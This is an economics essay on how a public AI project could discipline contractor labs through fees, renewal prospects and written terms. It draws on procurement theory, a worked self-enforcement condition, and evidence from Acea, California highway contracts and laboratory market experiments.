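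The idea that future business disciplines a contractor has been traced to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers had to trust them with precious metals.

The premium must be larger when customers want quality far above what they can check before buying. It can be smaller when they buy more often or when the firm expects its sales to grow. An AI project that developed better tests could therefore pay a lab a smaller premium, because the lab could cheat only on what the tests missed.

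A buyer can use future business to discipline a contractor without making it rich. Klein and Leffler show that a firm can have a great deal to lose even if it makes only ordinary profits over its lifetime. High premiums attract new firms, and firms compete by spending on things they could not resell, such as a shop sign or fittings that suit only one building. The premium only repays this spending, but once a firm has spent the money, it can recover it only by keeping its customers. Some franchisers create the same effect by owning the land under a franchisee's shop, so a franchisee that loses the franchise also loses its investment in fixtures.

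A lab might spend $234 million of its own money on a secure research centre that is useless for anything but the project. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, it could recover the money through $40 million a year of extra income over ten years, making no more than a normal return on the whole venture. But once the centre opened, the lab would have future income with a present value of $234 million to lose. An extension that persuades a contractor to invest therefore also gives it more reason to behave, which is one reason to take FAI's point about investment seriously.

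This reason would be weaker if the project reimbursed the lab for the centre. The lab would then have no money of its own to recover, and the centre would add to its rent only if having it brought another benefit.

The customers in Klein and Leffler's model can easily go elsewhere, but a public project that had given all its work to one lab might not be able to. Cesi and colleagues consider a regulator that cannot drop a monopoly firm. Instead, the regulator sets a price that leaves the firm a profit while quality stays high. If quality falls, it permanently returns to the less generous price it would set if it expected no cooperation. As long as both sides care enough about the future, the firm maintains the quality and the regulator keeps paying for it.

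A project could do something similar by moving a disappointing lab to less attractive work or worse terms. This is a smaller threat than expulsion but may be easier to believe. Cesi and colleagues also find that more frequent price reviews help, because the firm has less time to profit from cheating before the regulator responds.

The buyer must keep its promises too. Baker and colleagues study a buyer who promises bonuses for valuable output but could take the output and refuse to pay. Both sides are tempted to break their word, and the buyer is most tempted when it owes the largest bonus. They show that when the buyer owns the output, the arrangement can last only if the largest and smallest promised bonuses differ by no more than the present value of what the relationship adds over the next-best arrangement.

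Suppose that a buyer and a contractor together gain $30 million a year from their relationship, that their next-best arrangement would give them $24 million, and that the interest rate is 10%. The extra $6 million a year is worth $60 million today. The buyer can credibly promise $50 million for excellent work and nothing for poor work, but not $80 million, because breaking that promise would save the buyer more than the two sides would lose by ending the relationship.

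Who owns the models affects the temptation to break a promise. Because MacAskill's project would own them, a lab that never received its bonus could not hold the model back. If the lab owned the model, it would be better protected against nonpayment, but it would also have a reason to make the model valuable to other customers so that it could bargain for a better price. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, neither arrangement is always better.

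The result also means that a good fallback can destroy cooperation. If the next-best arrangement created $29 million a year instead of $24 million, the relationship would add only $1 million a year and could support a gap of only $10 million between bonuses. A lab with excellent commercial prospects might be a better partner in every technical respect but harder to hold to an unwritten promise.

### The self-enforcement condition

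Imagine an AI lab that has promised to put its best safety researchers on a public project. It could quietly move them to its own commercial products and staff the project with beginners. Whether the prospect of staying in the project is enough to stop it depends on:

- *g*, what the lab gains by cheating once;
- *p*, the probability that the project notices;
- *q*, the probability that the project, having noticed, ends the relationship;
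- *r*, the lab's rent from the project each year;
- *n*, the number of years of rent it would lose;
- *d*, the discount factor.

The lab loses its place with probability *p* × *q*. If that happens, it loses *r* next year, which is worth *dr* today, then *r* the year after, which is worth *d*²*r*, and so on for *n* years. A lab that cares only about money will therefore keep its promise if

*g* ≤ *p q r* (*d* + *d*² + … + *d*ⁿ).

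This is the self-enforcement condition. The sum in brackets equals *d*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*), which is the present value of future business, measured in years of rent.

Klein and Leffler's result is a special case. In their model, customers always notice cheating and always leave, so *p* and *q* are both 1, and the relationship could go on forever. At a 5% interest rate, the sum in brackets is then 20. Their figure was 21 because they counted the whole profit from a year of cheating, whereas *g* is only the excess over an honest year's profit.

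Suppose a lab earns a rent of $40 million a year and would lose ten years of that rent if the project dropped it. If the lab cheats, the project has a 50% chance of noticing and, if it notices, a 50% chance of dropping the lab. These figures are invented, and the sums for a real frontier lab could be far larger.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the sum in brackets is about 5.86, so the ten years of rent are worth $234 million today. The lab has a one-in-four chance of losing them, so its expected loss is about $59 million. With a discount factor of 0.6, the sum is about 1.49, the rent is worth $60 million, and the expected loss is about $15 million.

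By comparison, if $50 million of fee is at risk and the project withholds all of it whenever it notices cheating, a lab that cheats expects to lose half, or $25 million. So future business is more than twice as strong an incentive as the fee when the discount factor is 0.9, and a good deal weaker when it is 0.6.

If the lab would gain $40 million by moving the safety researchers, the fee would not deter it, and the prospect of staying in the project would deter it only at the higher discount factor. If the lab would gain $20 million, the fee would be enough to deter it, but the prospect of staying would still not be enough at the lower discount factor.

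The discount factor reflects both interest and the chance that an election, a budget cut or a change in technology will end the relationship. Interest alone could not plausibly bring it down to 0.6. At an interest rate of 5%, a factor of 0.9 implies a chance of about 5% or 6% each year that the relationship will end, and a factor of 0.6 implies a chance of 37%. The two incentives are equally strong at a factor of about 0.72, which implies a yearly chance of roughly 24%. I would not rule out a chance that high for an international AI project in its first years.

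Future business looks better than this comparison suggests, because the same money can deter cheating in several years. A fee that a lab could lose in year five gives it a reason to behave only in that year. If the lab instead expects rent in year five, it has a reason to behave in each of the four years before, because cheating in any of them could cost it that rent, although it has less rent left to lose as the contract runs out.

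Future business also disciplines a contractor more than fees do when problems are discovered late. If the project learns that the lab hid a flaw two years earlier, the project has probably already paid the fee but can still refuse to renew the lab's contract.

### What would change the ranking

The table starts from the example with a discount factor of 0.9 and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of losing future business | Value of losing the fee |
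|---|---|---|
| None | $59 million | $25 million |
| Discount factor of 0.6 | $15 million | $25 million |
| Project drops the lab one time in ten, not one in two | $12 million | $25 million |
| Rent of $15 million a year, not $40 million | $22 million | $25 million |
| Three years to lose, not ten | $24 million | $25 million |
| Project notices one time in four, not one in two | $29 million | $12.5 million |
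| Project withholds only 30% of the fee | $59 million | $7.5 million |

The case for future business is fairly easy to overturn. If the project would rarely carry out its threat to withhold future work, or the lab could do nearly as well elsewhere, the fee is the stronger incentive even when both sides expect a long relationship. But assuming that the project always withholds the whole fee is generous to the fee, given NASA's record. If the project withheld only 30% of it, future business would be the stronger incentive even at a discount factor of 0.6, at $15 million compared with $7.5 million for the fee.

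The chance that the project notices cheating doesn't change which penalty is larger, as long as it is the same for both, because it reduces them in the same proportion. But it does affect whether either penalty is large enough to deter cheating. If the project noticed one time in ten, the threat of losing future business would be worth about $12 million and the fee $5 million, and neither would deter a lab that stood to gain $20 million by cheating.

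The argument for future business therefore rests on several things that theory cannot settle:

- whether contractors really do better work when more business depends on it;
- whether a public buyer would end the contract of a lab it relied on, which sets *q*;
- how much a frontier lab would lose by leaving, compared with its commercial alternatives, which sets *r*;
- whether the project could recognise unsafe work in time, which sets *p*;
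- how long both sides expect the project to last, which sets *d* and *n*.

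## The case for fees and written terms, and the case for combining them with future business

The first argument for fees is that they can deter ordinary faults, which the threat of losing future business does little to prevent. Suppose an AI lab working for a public project delivers a safety report two months late. The project could take $2 million off the lab's fee. It could also drop the lab, but nobody would expect it to, because replacing a frontier lab would cost far more than a late report does.

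### Penalties that fit the fault

The self-enforcement condition used a single figure for the chance that the project would drop a lab after noticing a fault. In practice, that chance would depend on the size of the fault. If changing labs would cost the project $150 million, it might do so after a serious security breach but not after a fault that cost it $5 million, and the lab would know this. The lab could commit 20 such faults in a year without any one of them justifying its replacement, even if it had $234 million of future rent to lose. With a fee, the project could deduct something for each fault.

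A fee also works sooner than an extension. A project that judged the work every six months could withhold money within the year, whereas Brookhaven's contractor feels the effect of losing an extension about five years later.

Once a lab has met a written target, the government owes it the fee. If a new government dislikes the project and refuses to pay, the lab can sue. A lab that did excellent work in the hope of renewal usually has no legal claim if the contract isn't renewed.

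The known weakness of fees is that officials tend to pay them almost in full, regardless of how good the work was. Written targets leave officials less to decide, but they don't cover aspects of quality that can't be verified.

### Incumbents and the rivals they outlast

A buyer that rewards good work with more work has fewer chances to see what other firms could do. Edwards warned that award-term contracts could take work off the market for ten to twenty years, and doubted that this would serve taxpayers. The losing firms have little reason to keep a team together that long for work they cannot bid on. When the contract ends, the buyer may have only one credible bidder and so be unable to threaten convincingly to hire another firm.

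Economists had already argued about a similar problem in public utilities. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) reviews the debate. In 1968 Harold Demsetz pointed out that a town with room for only one water or electricity company could auction the right to serve the town, called the franchise, to the firm that offered to charge the lowest price, instead of regulating the company's prices. The legal scholar Richard Posner recommended this for cable television in 1972.

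Oliver Williamson replied in 1976 that competition before the first award does not guarantee competition at renewal. By then the winner has built a network that suits only that town and has years of experience running it, so its rivals no longer bid on equal terms. The original contract offers limited protection, because nobody can foresee everything that will matter over 15 or 20 years.

Williamson's main example was Oakland, California. In 1970 the city invited bids for a 15-year cable franchise and promised it to the company with the lowest monthly charge for basic service, leaving the price of extra services to later agreement. The contract set damages and let the city terminate if the company fell behind schedule. The simple rule for choosing a winner encouraged misleading bids, and the city and the company then quarrelled over price, quality and timing. Oakland was unable or unwilling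 to take over the system and hand it to another operator. Pablo Spiller, a former colleague of Williamson's, concludes more generally in *Williamson's Contributions to Our Understanding of Public Sector Institutions* that franchise bidding may end up with the same flaws as the regulation it was supposed to replace.

Williamson recognised that one city might not be typical. Mark Zupan later found that only 7 of 3,516 cable communities, about one in 500, had not renewed with the existing company. Yet the companies did not seem to exploit their position much. When Zupan compared 59 renewals with 66 new franchises from the same period, only two of six terms differed significantly, the number of channels and the price of the leading premium service. He attributed this to the companies' reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the possibility that a city would run the system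 itself.

Robin Prager surveyed 221 communities and also found that most were satisfied, although more than 20% reported problems such as serious disputes, delays or mediocre quality. Crocker and Masten object that neither researcher had a comparison to show whether the same towns would have done better or worse under regulation.

I don't think we can conclude much about AI labs from the cable record. A renewal rate of nearly 100% could mean that cities were afraid to switch, or that few companies deserved to lose their franchise. But Zupan's explanation includes both reputations and penalty clauses, so the results offer little support for relying on either alone.

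An incumbent lab would know the project's software, its security rules and the habits of its officials, and such knowledge can be a valuable advantage. *Learning by Drilling*, a study of the Texas oil industry, found that an oil company and its drilling contractor become more productive as they work together, and that the contractor generally cannot take the full gain to another customer. A contractor that shares in the gain therefore has more to lose by behaving badly, but the buyer also loses more by replacing it.

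### Small groups of suppliers and collusion

A project could depend less on one lab by hiring several and inviting them to compete every year or two. Calzolari and Spagnolo (2009), in *Relational Contracts and Competitive Screening*, study a buyer that needs the same job done repeatedly and cares about unverifiable quality. The buyer doesn't know the suppliers' changing costs. It decides how many firms may bid and how long each contract runs, and excludes firms that do poor work.

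The threat of being shut out is weaker with more bidders. In the earlier example, one lab expected a rent of $40 million a year, and the threat of losing it was a deterrent worth $59 million. If three labs had an equal chance of winning each year's work, each would expect only a third of that rent, and the deterrent would fall to about $20 million, less than the $25 million deterrent from the fee. Competition would also push down the rent, weakening the deterrent further.

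Longer contracts also weaken the threat of replacement. If a lab cheats in the first year of a five-year contract and the project cannot replace it until the contract ends, the lab keeps its rent for four more years, and the deterrent falls from $59 million to about $28 million.

Calzolari and Spagnolo recommend different arrangements depending on how much unverifiable quality matters:

- if it matters little, or there are few possible suppliers, the buyer should hold open auctions and pay discretionary bonuses;
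- if it is crucial, the buyer should negotiate with one supplier and keep renewing its contract as long as the work is good;
- in between, the buyer should let a small group of trusted suppliers compete, and make the group smaller as unverifiable quality becomes more important.

Toyota, for example, traditionally kept a small, stable group of suppliers. It looked after their profitability, gave the best performers a larger share of its orders and replaced those that fell short. General Motors relied more on open competition. Adjusting shares in this way partly addresses the complaint that future business is all-or-nothing, because a project with three labs could cut a disappointing lab's share of next year's work from 40% to 30%.

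Short contracts might also harm investment less than expected. Calzolari and Spagnolo cite a study of British railway companies by Affuso and Newbery, which found that shorter contracts increased discretionary investment, apparently because companies wanted to win the franchise again. NASA and the Federal Acquisition Institute expect the opposite effect.

But a small group of firms that meet often can also learn to cooperate against the buyer. Suppose three labs secretly agree to keep their prices high and equally split the extra profit of $60 million a year. If the arrangement lasts indefinitely and the discount factor is 0.9, each lab's share is worth $200 million, including this year's $20 million.

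1. With one-year contracts, a lab that undercuts the others wins $60 million and then nothing, because the agreement collapses. It does better by sticking to the agreement.
2. With five-year contracts, the same lab wins about $246 million before the others can respond, so undercutting pays.
3. With twelve labs and one-year contracts, each share is worth only $50 million, so undercutting pays again.

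So the conditions that help the buyer discipline its suppliers also help the suppliers discipline each other.

Calzolari and Spagnolo argue that when unverifiable quality is very important, a buyer can sometimes be better off with suppliers that collude. Collusion raises the suppliers' profits, so they have more to lose if the buyer excludes them from future contracts. In an earlier version of the work, *Reputational Commitments and Collusion in Procurement* (2006), they suggest that a buyer of research might even encourage firms to form a legal consortium.

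I would be wary of applying this argument to frontier AI, because it assumes that the buyer always sees the quality of the work. A public project might depend on rival labs to point out each other's mistakes. Labs that had learned to agree on prices might also agree to keep quiet about safety problems, and the project would then be less likely to notice them.

### Treating bidders equally

Private companies can favour suppliers they trust, but public buyers usually have to treat bidders equally, partly to prevent corruption. This looks like a serious objection to relying on future business, because if officials cannot consider a firm's past work when they award the next contract, bad work does not reduce the firm's chance of winning it.

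The strength of the objection depends on the jurisdiction. Albano, Cesi and Iozzi (2016), in *Public Procurement with Unverifiable Quality*, contrast American rules, which tell agencies to weigh past performance, with those of the European Union, where a buyer can use it only to exclude a firm. The EU's 2014 directive permits exclusion for significant or persistent failures that led to early termination, damages or a similar sanction, so a buyer couldn't mark a contractor down for work that was merely disappointing. Two of the nine founding members in MacAskill's sketch, Germany and the Netherlands, belong to the EU, although an international project might well write its own purchasing rules.

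Albano and colleagues propose a milder penalty than exclusion. A firm that did poor work may still bid, but the buyer adds a handicap to the firm's price when comparing offers.

Suppose two labs compete every year. Each lab's basic cost is equally likely to be $100 million or $130 million, and providing good quality, which can't be verified, costs another $10 million. When one lab is cheaper than the other, it wins and makes $30 million. When their costs are equal, competition leaves no profit. A lab that skimps on quality saves $10 million immediately, but the project then handicaps all of that lab's future bids.

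With a handicap of $20 million, the lab's profit falls by $10 million in each year that it has the lower cost, rather than by the full $20 million, because it goes on skimping. The lab has the lower cost one year in four, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the penalty is worth $22.5 million today. That is more than the $10 million it saved, so the lab does the work properly. With a handicap of $12 million, the penalty would be worth only $4.5 million, too little to stop the lab from skimping. Above $40 million the lab could never win at a profit, so a larger handicap would not increase the penalty.

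If the threat works, the buyer never has to carry it out. The buyer gets good quality without paying more than it would in an ordinary competition, whereas customers in Klein and Leffler's model pay a premium. But the threat works only if winning is profitable. If the two labs always had the same costs, neither would profit from winning, so neither would fear a handicap.

Some buyers may not be allowed to use handicaps either. For them, *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) suggests using the reserve price, the highest price the buyer will accept from anyone. The buyer sets a generous reserve price as long as contractors deliver good quality. If one doesn't, the buyer lowers it for everybody, so that no winner can make a profit.

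This treats bidders alike, but it also punishes those that did nothing wrong. It also requires a buyer that could accept going without a contractor. Albano and colleagues find that it works only if the buyer doesn't value the project too highly and cares enough about quality, although these conditions are less strict for a buyer that can commit itself in advance. I doubt the threat would be credible in an AI project that governments had set up to stay ahead of their competitors, because they would be unlikely to risk a year without a lab.

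*To discriminate or not to discriminate* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2025) compares the two methods. If the normal reserve price is high enough for every firm to bid, the buyer does equally well with either. A lower reserve price saves money, but the buyer gets lower quality and sometimes no project. The handicap is therefore better when both the project and its quality are very valuable, which describes frontier AI fairly well. Neither method is always easier to sustain.

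So the equal-treatment objection is more a limit on the tools a public project could use than a reason to reject future business as an incentive. Handicaps also make that incentive more like a fee, because the buyer can vary the size of the handicap.

### Matching the incentive to the work

If each incentive can fill gaps in the other, a project would do better to use both. In *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts*, a survey of contract enforcement, MacLeod (2006) concludes that neither repeat business nor paying people more than they could earn elsewhere is generally the most efficient arrangement. Performance pay and better courts can often increase what the two sides produce together.

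MacLeod distinguishes normal goods, which fail only occasionally, from innovative goods, which succeed only occasionally. A shipment of fruit is a normal good, and the services of a researcher looking for a new discovery are an innovative one.

Frontier AI work includes both tasks that often fail despite good effort and tasks that a competent lab should rarely fail. Suppose that 60% of a lab's ambitious research projects fail however hard it tries. A buyer that dropped the lab after its first failure would, on average, lose a good partner in under two projects. It would do better to pay a bonus for each success. In security, however, a competent lab should avoid serious breaches nearly all the time, so a breach is stronger evidence about the lab's conduct, and the threat of removal makes more sense.

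Written terms also change what counts as breaking a promise. MacLeod's example is a contract that sets one price for good work and a lower price for defective work. A seller that accepts the lower price has kept its word, and its reputation suffers only if it refuses to pay back the difference. A project could use such terms to deal with delays and missed targets without damaging the relationship. I would not use them for concealed accidents, because a lab might decide that concealing one is worth the deduction.

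### When a good contract undermines trust

A less obvious danger of combining the two incentives is that a sufficiently good formal contract can make informal promises impossible to keep, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy show in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1993).

Formal incentives can go wrong. At the food company Heinz, managers earned bonuses only if profits rose every year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. At Sears, mechanics on commission misled customers into authorising unnecessary car repairs. Many firms reduce this problem by adding a bonus that depends on a manager's judgement. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, such a bonus typically made up half of a worker's pay.

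In the model, a firm can pay two bonuses. The formal bonus depends on a score that a court could check. The informal bonus depends on the worker's real contribution, which only the firm and the worker can see. The score is an imperfect measure of that contribution, because on some days useful work barely raises it and on others a little effort raises it a lot. The size of this distortion is a variance, *v*, which would be zero for a perfect score.

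A total bonus of 1 gives the worker exactly the right incentive. If the firm pays only a formal bonus, the best amount is 1/(1 + *v*), which is smaller when the score is worse. If it also pays an informal bonus *b*, the best formal bonus falls to (1 − *b*)/(1 + *v*).

The firm is tempted to keep the informal bonus for itself. If it does, the worker will never trust it again but may still accept a purely formal contract. The firm therefore keeps its promise only if

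yearly profit with both bonuses − yearly profit after breaking the promise ≥ *r* × *b*,

where *r* is the interest rate. The profit after breaking the promise comes from the formal contract alone, or is zero if that contract would lose money. The table applies the formulas of Baker and colleagues with the values they use in an illustration, including an interest rate of 8%.

| Distortion in the score (*v*) | Best formal bonus, used alone | Informal bonus, using both | Formal bonus, using both |
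|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| 4 | None, as it would lose money | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| 20 | None, as it would lose money | 0.71 | 0.01 |

From the bottom up, a better score at first slightly strengthens the informal promise, because it makes the relationship more valuable. Once *v* falls below about 3.2, the firm could make money from the formal contract alone, and with each further improvement it loses less by breaking its promise. Below about 0.9, the worker cannot trust the firm to pay any informal bonus.

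Here the firm that pays is tempted to cheat, but the same reasoning applies to a lab. Suppose a lab that was dropped from the project's most sensitive work could still win routine, fully specified jobs from it, such as running standard tests, with a rent of $25 million a year. Being dropped would then cost the lab $15 million a year instead of $40 million. The deterrent would fall from about $59 million to $22 million, which is less than the $25 million deterrent from the fee. The fee becomes the stronger deterrent once the routine work is worth more than about $23 million a year.

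The project could keep the threat at full strength by refusing to give the lab any work. But that would mean turning away a contractor whose routine work was good, which the rules on equal treatment might not allow.

### Using both

Even a weakened threat to end the relationship is useful alongside a fee. Take again the lab that would gain $40 million by moving its safety researchers. Neither the $25 million deterrent from the fee nor the $22 million deterrent from the weakened threat would stop it alone. But if the project notices the move, it can both withhold this year's fee and end the relationship, so the combined deterrent is $47 million and the lab keeps its promise.

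Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1994), the published version of the paper, describes a similar result. In some circumstances, the right combination of formal and informal contracts is profitable even though neither would be alone. This happens when the score is too poor to support a contract on its own but good enough to improve one that already rests partly on trust. AI safety tests might well be like this, because they measure part of what a project wants but labs can train for them.

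The formulas also suggest how to divide the incentives between formal fees and future business. In the table's second row, a firm that can credibly promise an informal bonus cuts its formal bonus by more than half, from 0.33 to 0.15. A project confident of rewarding good work with renewal could likewise attach less money to its tests, which would give the lab less reason to game them. A project that expected to last only a few years should rely more on the formal fee, because its promises would be worth less.

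Officials could also measure performance objectively but decide afterwards how much the measurement should count. For example, they could pay less for a high test score if they saw that the lab had trained its model for the test. Baker and colleagues find that this can correct a misleading score, but it gives the payer a new excuse to withhold money. They recommend fixing part of the payment in advance, so that less of it depends on the payer's good faith.

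Buyers may rely less on formal incentives when they have an ongoing relationship with a contractor. Corts and Singh (2004), in *The Effect of Repeated Interaction on Contract Choice*, studied contracts for offshore oil drilling. A fixed price gives a driller a strong formal incentive to save time and money. Oil companies were less likely to choose a fixed price the more often they dealt with the same driller, which suggests that they were using the relationship in place of the formal incentive. The result became stronger when Corts and Singh accounted for companies not assigning drillers to projects at random.

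Repeated dealings reduce the need for a strong contract, but they can also make one easier to write, because the two sides learn what it should cover. The first effect was larger in offshore drilling. The second might be larger in AI, where a project could learn a great deal from its early contracts about what to test and what to forbid.

It is also unclear whether the oil companies relaxed their contracts because they expected more business with the driller or because they had come to trust it. In a laboratory experiment by Beuve and Desrieux, *Repeated Interactions and Endogenous Contractual Incompleteness*, participants' past dealings influenced how much they invested in a complete contract more than the prospect of future dealings did. If officials behave the same way, they might relax a lab's written terms after several good years even if the project is about to end and the lab has little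 future business to lose.

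## Does the prospect of more work change what contractors do?

In December 2007, Rome's electricity company told its contractors that their record on past jobs would soon count when it awarded new ones. At the time they passed about 25% of its quality and safety checks. When it first awarded work under the new rule, more than two years later, they passed over 80%.

This is good evidence that the prospect of future business can change what contractors do, but much weaker evidence that it works better than a fee, because these contractors had never faced an enforced financial penalty.

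### An Italian utility that graded its contractors

The company, Acea, supplies electricity and water to about 1.6 million customers. In *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes*, Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues (2023) studied ten years of Acea's records, covering 8,974 audits of 634 contracts with 73 contractors. The contractors maintain and upgrade the electricity grid, which exposes their workers to shocks, burns and explosions.

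After some fatal accidents, Acea replaced its auditors' written memos with a list of 136 items, from helmets and warning signs to the quality of materials. Each week it sent three randomly chosen engineers to inspect randomly chosen sites. They could check 34 of the items on a typical visit, and marked each as a pass or a fail. The random selection made it hard for a contractor to prepare for a visit or to bribe the right inspector.

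The new audits began in October 2007, but Acea at first concealed their purpose. Two months later it announced that it would stop awarding contracts on price alone. Price would count for 75% of a bidder's score and a "reputation index" for 25%. The index was the share of audited items the firm had passed in the previous 12 months, weighted by importance.

A good record therefore allowed a firm to bid higher. On a job with a reserve price of €600,000, a firm with an index of 90% could bid €60,000 more than a firm with an index of 60% and still tie. The arrangement resembles the handicap that Albano and colleagues proposed for firms that do poor work.

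Contractors improved in nearly every category:

| Share of checks passed | Before the announcement | After it, before scored auctions | During scored auctions | After Acea dropped them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site safety | 31% | 75% | 92% | 96% |
| Site regularity | 10% | 61% | 84% | 94% |
| Carrying out the work | 19% | 84% | 97% | 98% |
| Documentation | 33% | 65% | 84% | 93% |
| Equipment and machinery | 70% | 93% | 96% | 95% |

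Most of the change came in the period shown in the second column, when Acea still awarded every contract on price. The contractors responded to the prospect of a better chance at later jobs before any had gained or lost a job because of its score.

The contractors' improvement looks like a response to the incentive, and not just to being watched. The audits had already run for two months when Acea explained them, and the sharp rise came after the announcement. Contractors also improved most on the items with the most weight in the index, which they had been most likely to fail before the announcement. However, Acea held five meetings to explain the system, so clearer instructions may have helped too.

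A firm could pass more checks while neglecting anything not on the list. Andreyanov and colleagues tested for this with the national regulator's figures on power cuts, which were not part of the index. Acea's customers had fewer and shorter blackouts after the announcement, relative to customers of other Italian utilities. The improvement was about 43 minutes a year per customer. (The paper prints this figure as hours, but its estimate of the benefit, €6.6 million a year, is consistent only with minutes.) In Acea's water business, which kept the old system, leakage did not improve relative to other suppliers.

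The better work cost Acea little or nothing. Just after the announcement, winning bids fell by 6% to 7% of the reserve price relative to those at other utilities. Only firms with a current contract could earn a score, so firms bid low to win contracts. Once most of them had high scores, prices returned to about their earlier level, then fell again when the scored auctions began. In the most pessimistic calculation, the reform raised Acea's costs by €2.2 million a year, well below the estimated benefit from fewer blackouts.

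The contractors bore the cost instead. A statistical model of the auctions suggests that scoring cut the winner's profit by about 12%, because careful but expensive firms now competed seriously with cheap but careless ones. Even before this cut, the estimated profit was under 2% of the reserve price, or about €11,000 on a €600,000 job. A small profit per job was apparently enough to change behaviour, probably because many of the improvements were cheap. In terms of the self-enforcement condition, contractors who cheated would have risked little future profit, but they would also have saved little money.

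Acea's contracts had always included penalties for bad work, but the company never enforced them because the Italian courts were so inefficient. So the study compares the prospect of future business with unenforced penalties. A fee that Acea could have withheld without going to court might have worked just as well.

The later evidence is harder to interpret. Bidders objected to the scoring, and Acea's staff disagreed about whether Italian and European law allowed it. In 2011, after about a year and 35 auctions, the company went back to awarding contracts on price. Compliance nevertheless stayed at around 90% or higher until the records end in 2017.

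If contractors had complied only in the hope of a better score, their work should have got worse, but it didn't. They may have already paid for better equipment and saved nothing by going back to the old kind. Acea had also given its inspectors a new power to suspend work when an audit revealed major problems. That power could explain the result equally well, so a public AI project can't conclude from Acea's experience that a temporary incentive produces lasting good habits.

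A change in the mix of firms may explain part of the improvement, but not most of it. Of the 70 firms that bid before the announcement, 36 never bid again, and only three new ones arrived. The departures were gradual, however, with no surge in December 2007, and essentially all the firms that remained active improved.

### Highway and software contracts

Acea's contractors all faced the same change at the same time. Another way to test the theory is to compare places and years with different amounts of future work, as long as those differences are unrelated to how well the firms get on. California's highway work comes close to meeting this condition, because the state decides when and where to build based on its transport needs.

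Gil and Marion (2009), in *The Role of Repeated Interactions, Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational [Sub]Contracting*, examined all 5,120 road contracts that the state's transport department put up for bid between May 1996 and October 2005. About 1,700 firms submitted some 26,000 bids. Each bidder had to name every subcontractor that would do a significant share of the work, so Gil and Marion could count how often the bidder had worked with each one before.

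The theory concerns a subcontractor that gets the job and then delays the work until the main contractor, which can't easily replace it halfway through, pays it more. If the subcontractor expects more work from the same firm, it has a reason not to do this, so the main contractor can expect lower costs and make a lower bid.

Firms with more past dealings bid slightly lower. A doubling of a firm's past dealings was associated with a bid less than 1% lower, or roughly $20,000 on the average bid of $3.1 million. Among the 20 firms that bid most often, those with more past dealings were also more likely to enter an auction.

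These advantages depended on future work. Past dealings lowered bids more when more contracts were coming up in the district, and had no detectable effect when none were coming up within a year. If old partners were cheaper only because they had learned to work together, the saving should have appeared even where no contracts were coming up.

The statistical evidence for this is moderate. In some versions of the analysis, the link between past dealings and future work only just passes a lenient test of significance, though an effect could exist and be too small to detect. But the published version, *Self-Enforcing Agreements and Relational Contracting* (Gil and Marion, 2013), reaches the same conclusion using a measure of future work meant to be independent of how productive a particular pair of firms is.

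Work expected within a year affected the value of past dealings, but contracts one to two years away had no detectable effect, perhaps because firms knew less about them and discounted them more heavily. This suggests that incentives as slow as Brookhaven's may have little effect. The comparison isn't exact, because a subcontractor in California could only hope for a share of future work, while a contractor with an award term knows which years it can earn.

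Gil and Marion measured bids and decisions to enter, so their results can't show whether anyone built better roads. The relationships were also between private firms, so a contractor could immediately stop giving work to a subcontractor that let it down, without going through an evaluation board or following a rule about equal treatment.

Reputation also seems to affect the contracts firms get. Banerjee and Duflo (2000), in *Reputation Effects and the Limits of Contracting*, collected data on 230 projects by 125 Indian firms that write customised software. Both the original contracts and the outcomes after renegotiation varied with firm characteristics that plausibly reflected reputation.

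This supports the idea that a good reputation is valuable. But a customer might give a well-known firm different terms because it already believes the firm is competent, whether or not the hope of more work makes the firm try harder. Corts and Singh's study of offshore drilling has the same limitation, because it also measured the type of contract the two sides chose, not the quality of the work.

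### Threats and bonuses in the laboratory

Experiments can measure quality directly and change one incentive at a time. *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004) describes the best-known design, a small market in which students in Zurich played buyers and sellers for real money. In each of 15 rounds, a buyer offered a price and requested a quality from 1 to 10. A seller who accepted then chose what quality to actually deliver. Each extra unit of quality earned the buyer 10 points and cost the seller between 1 and 3, so better work always raised their combined earnings from a trade but reduced the seller's own.

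In the first version, the experimenters enforced the promised quality, as a perfect court would. In the second, nobody enforced it, but buyers and sellers kept the same ID numbers, so a buyer could return to a good seller and avoid a bad one. In the third, nobody enforced quality and the ID numbers changed every round, so no relationship could form.

In *Competition and Relational Contracts*, Brown, Falk and Fehr (2011) repeated the experiment with sellers in short supply. Each market had ten buyers and seven sellers, instead of the original seven buyers and ten sellers.

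| Average quality, out of 10 | Sellers plentiful | Sellers scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters enforce quality | 9.3 | 9.6 |
| No enforcement, repeat dealing possible | 6.9 | 6.7 |
| No enforcement, one-off dealing only | 3.3 | 4.9 |

When sellers were plentiful, the chance to deal repeatedly more than doubled quality, closing 60% of the gap between one-off dealing and perfect enforcement. When sellers were scarce, it closed only about 38% of the gap, partly because quality in one-off dealings was already higher.

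Scarcity also made good work more expensive. When buyers and sellers could deal repeatedly, the average price rose from 40 points to 54, and the buyer's average profit fell from 29 points to 13. Sellers accepted 72% of renewal offers, compared with 98% when sellers were plentiful. Brown and colleagues suggest that quality held up because some sellers returned the favour when buyers paid them generously. A project that had to choose among a few frontier labs might have to rely on similar goodwill, but companies probably don't return favours as readily as students do.

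Quality rose slowly for about the first ten rounds and then dropped sharply at the end, as theory predicts for final periods. The drop began earlier and was larger when sellers were scarce.

Public projects can also stop and start when budgets run out. Linardi and Camerer found the same basic pattern in two groups of participants in *Can Relational Contracts Survive Stochastic Interruptions?* (2010). They then added random downturns, in which buyers could not hire for three rounds. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work as showing that relationships can survive such downturns.

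These experiments compare future business with nothing, or with perfect enforcement. A later experiment, in *Institutions and Contract Enforcement* (Falk, Huffman and Macleod, 2008), comes much closer to comparing future business with a fee. It used the same kind of market, with 408 students in Bonn over 18 rounds, and varied whether a buyer could drop a seller and whether it could pay a bonus. Six groups of 17 students played each of the four combinations.

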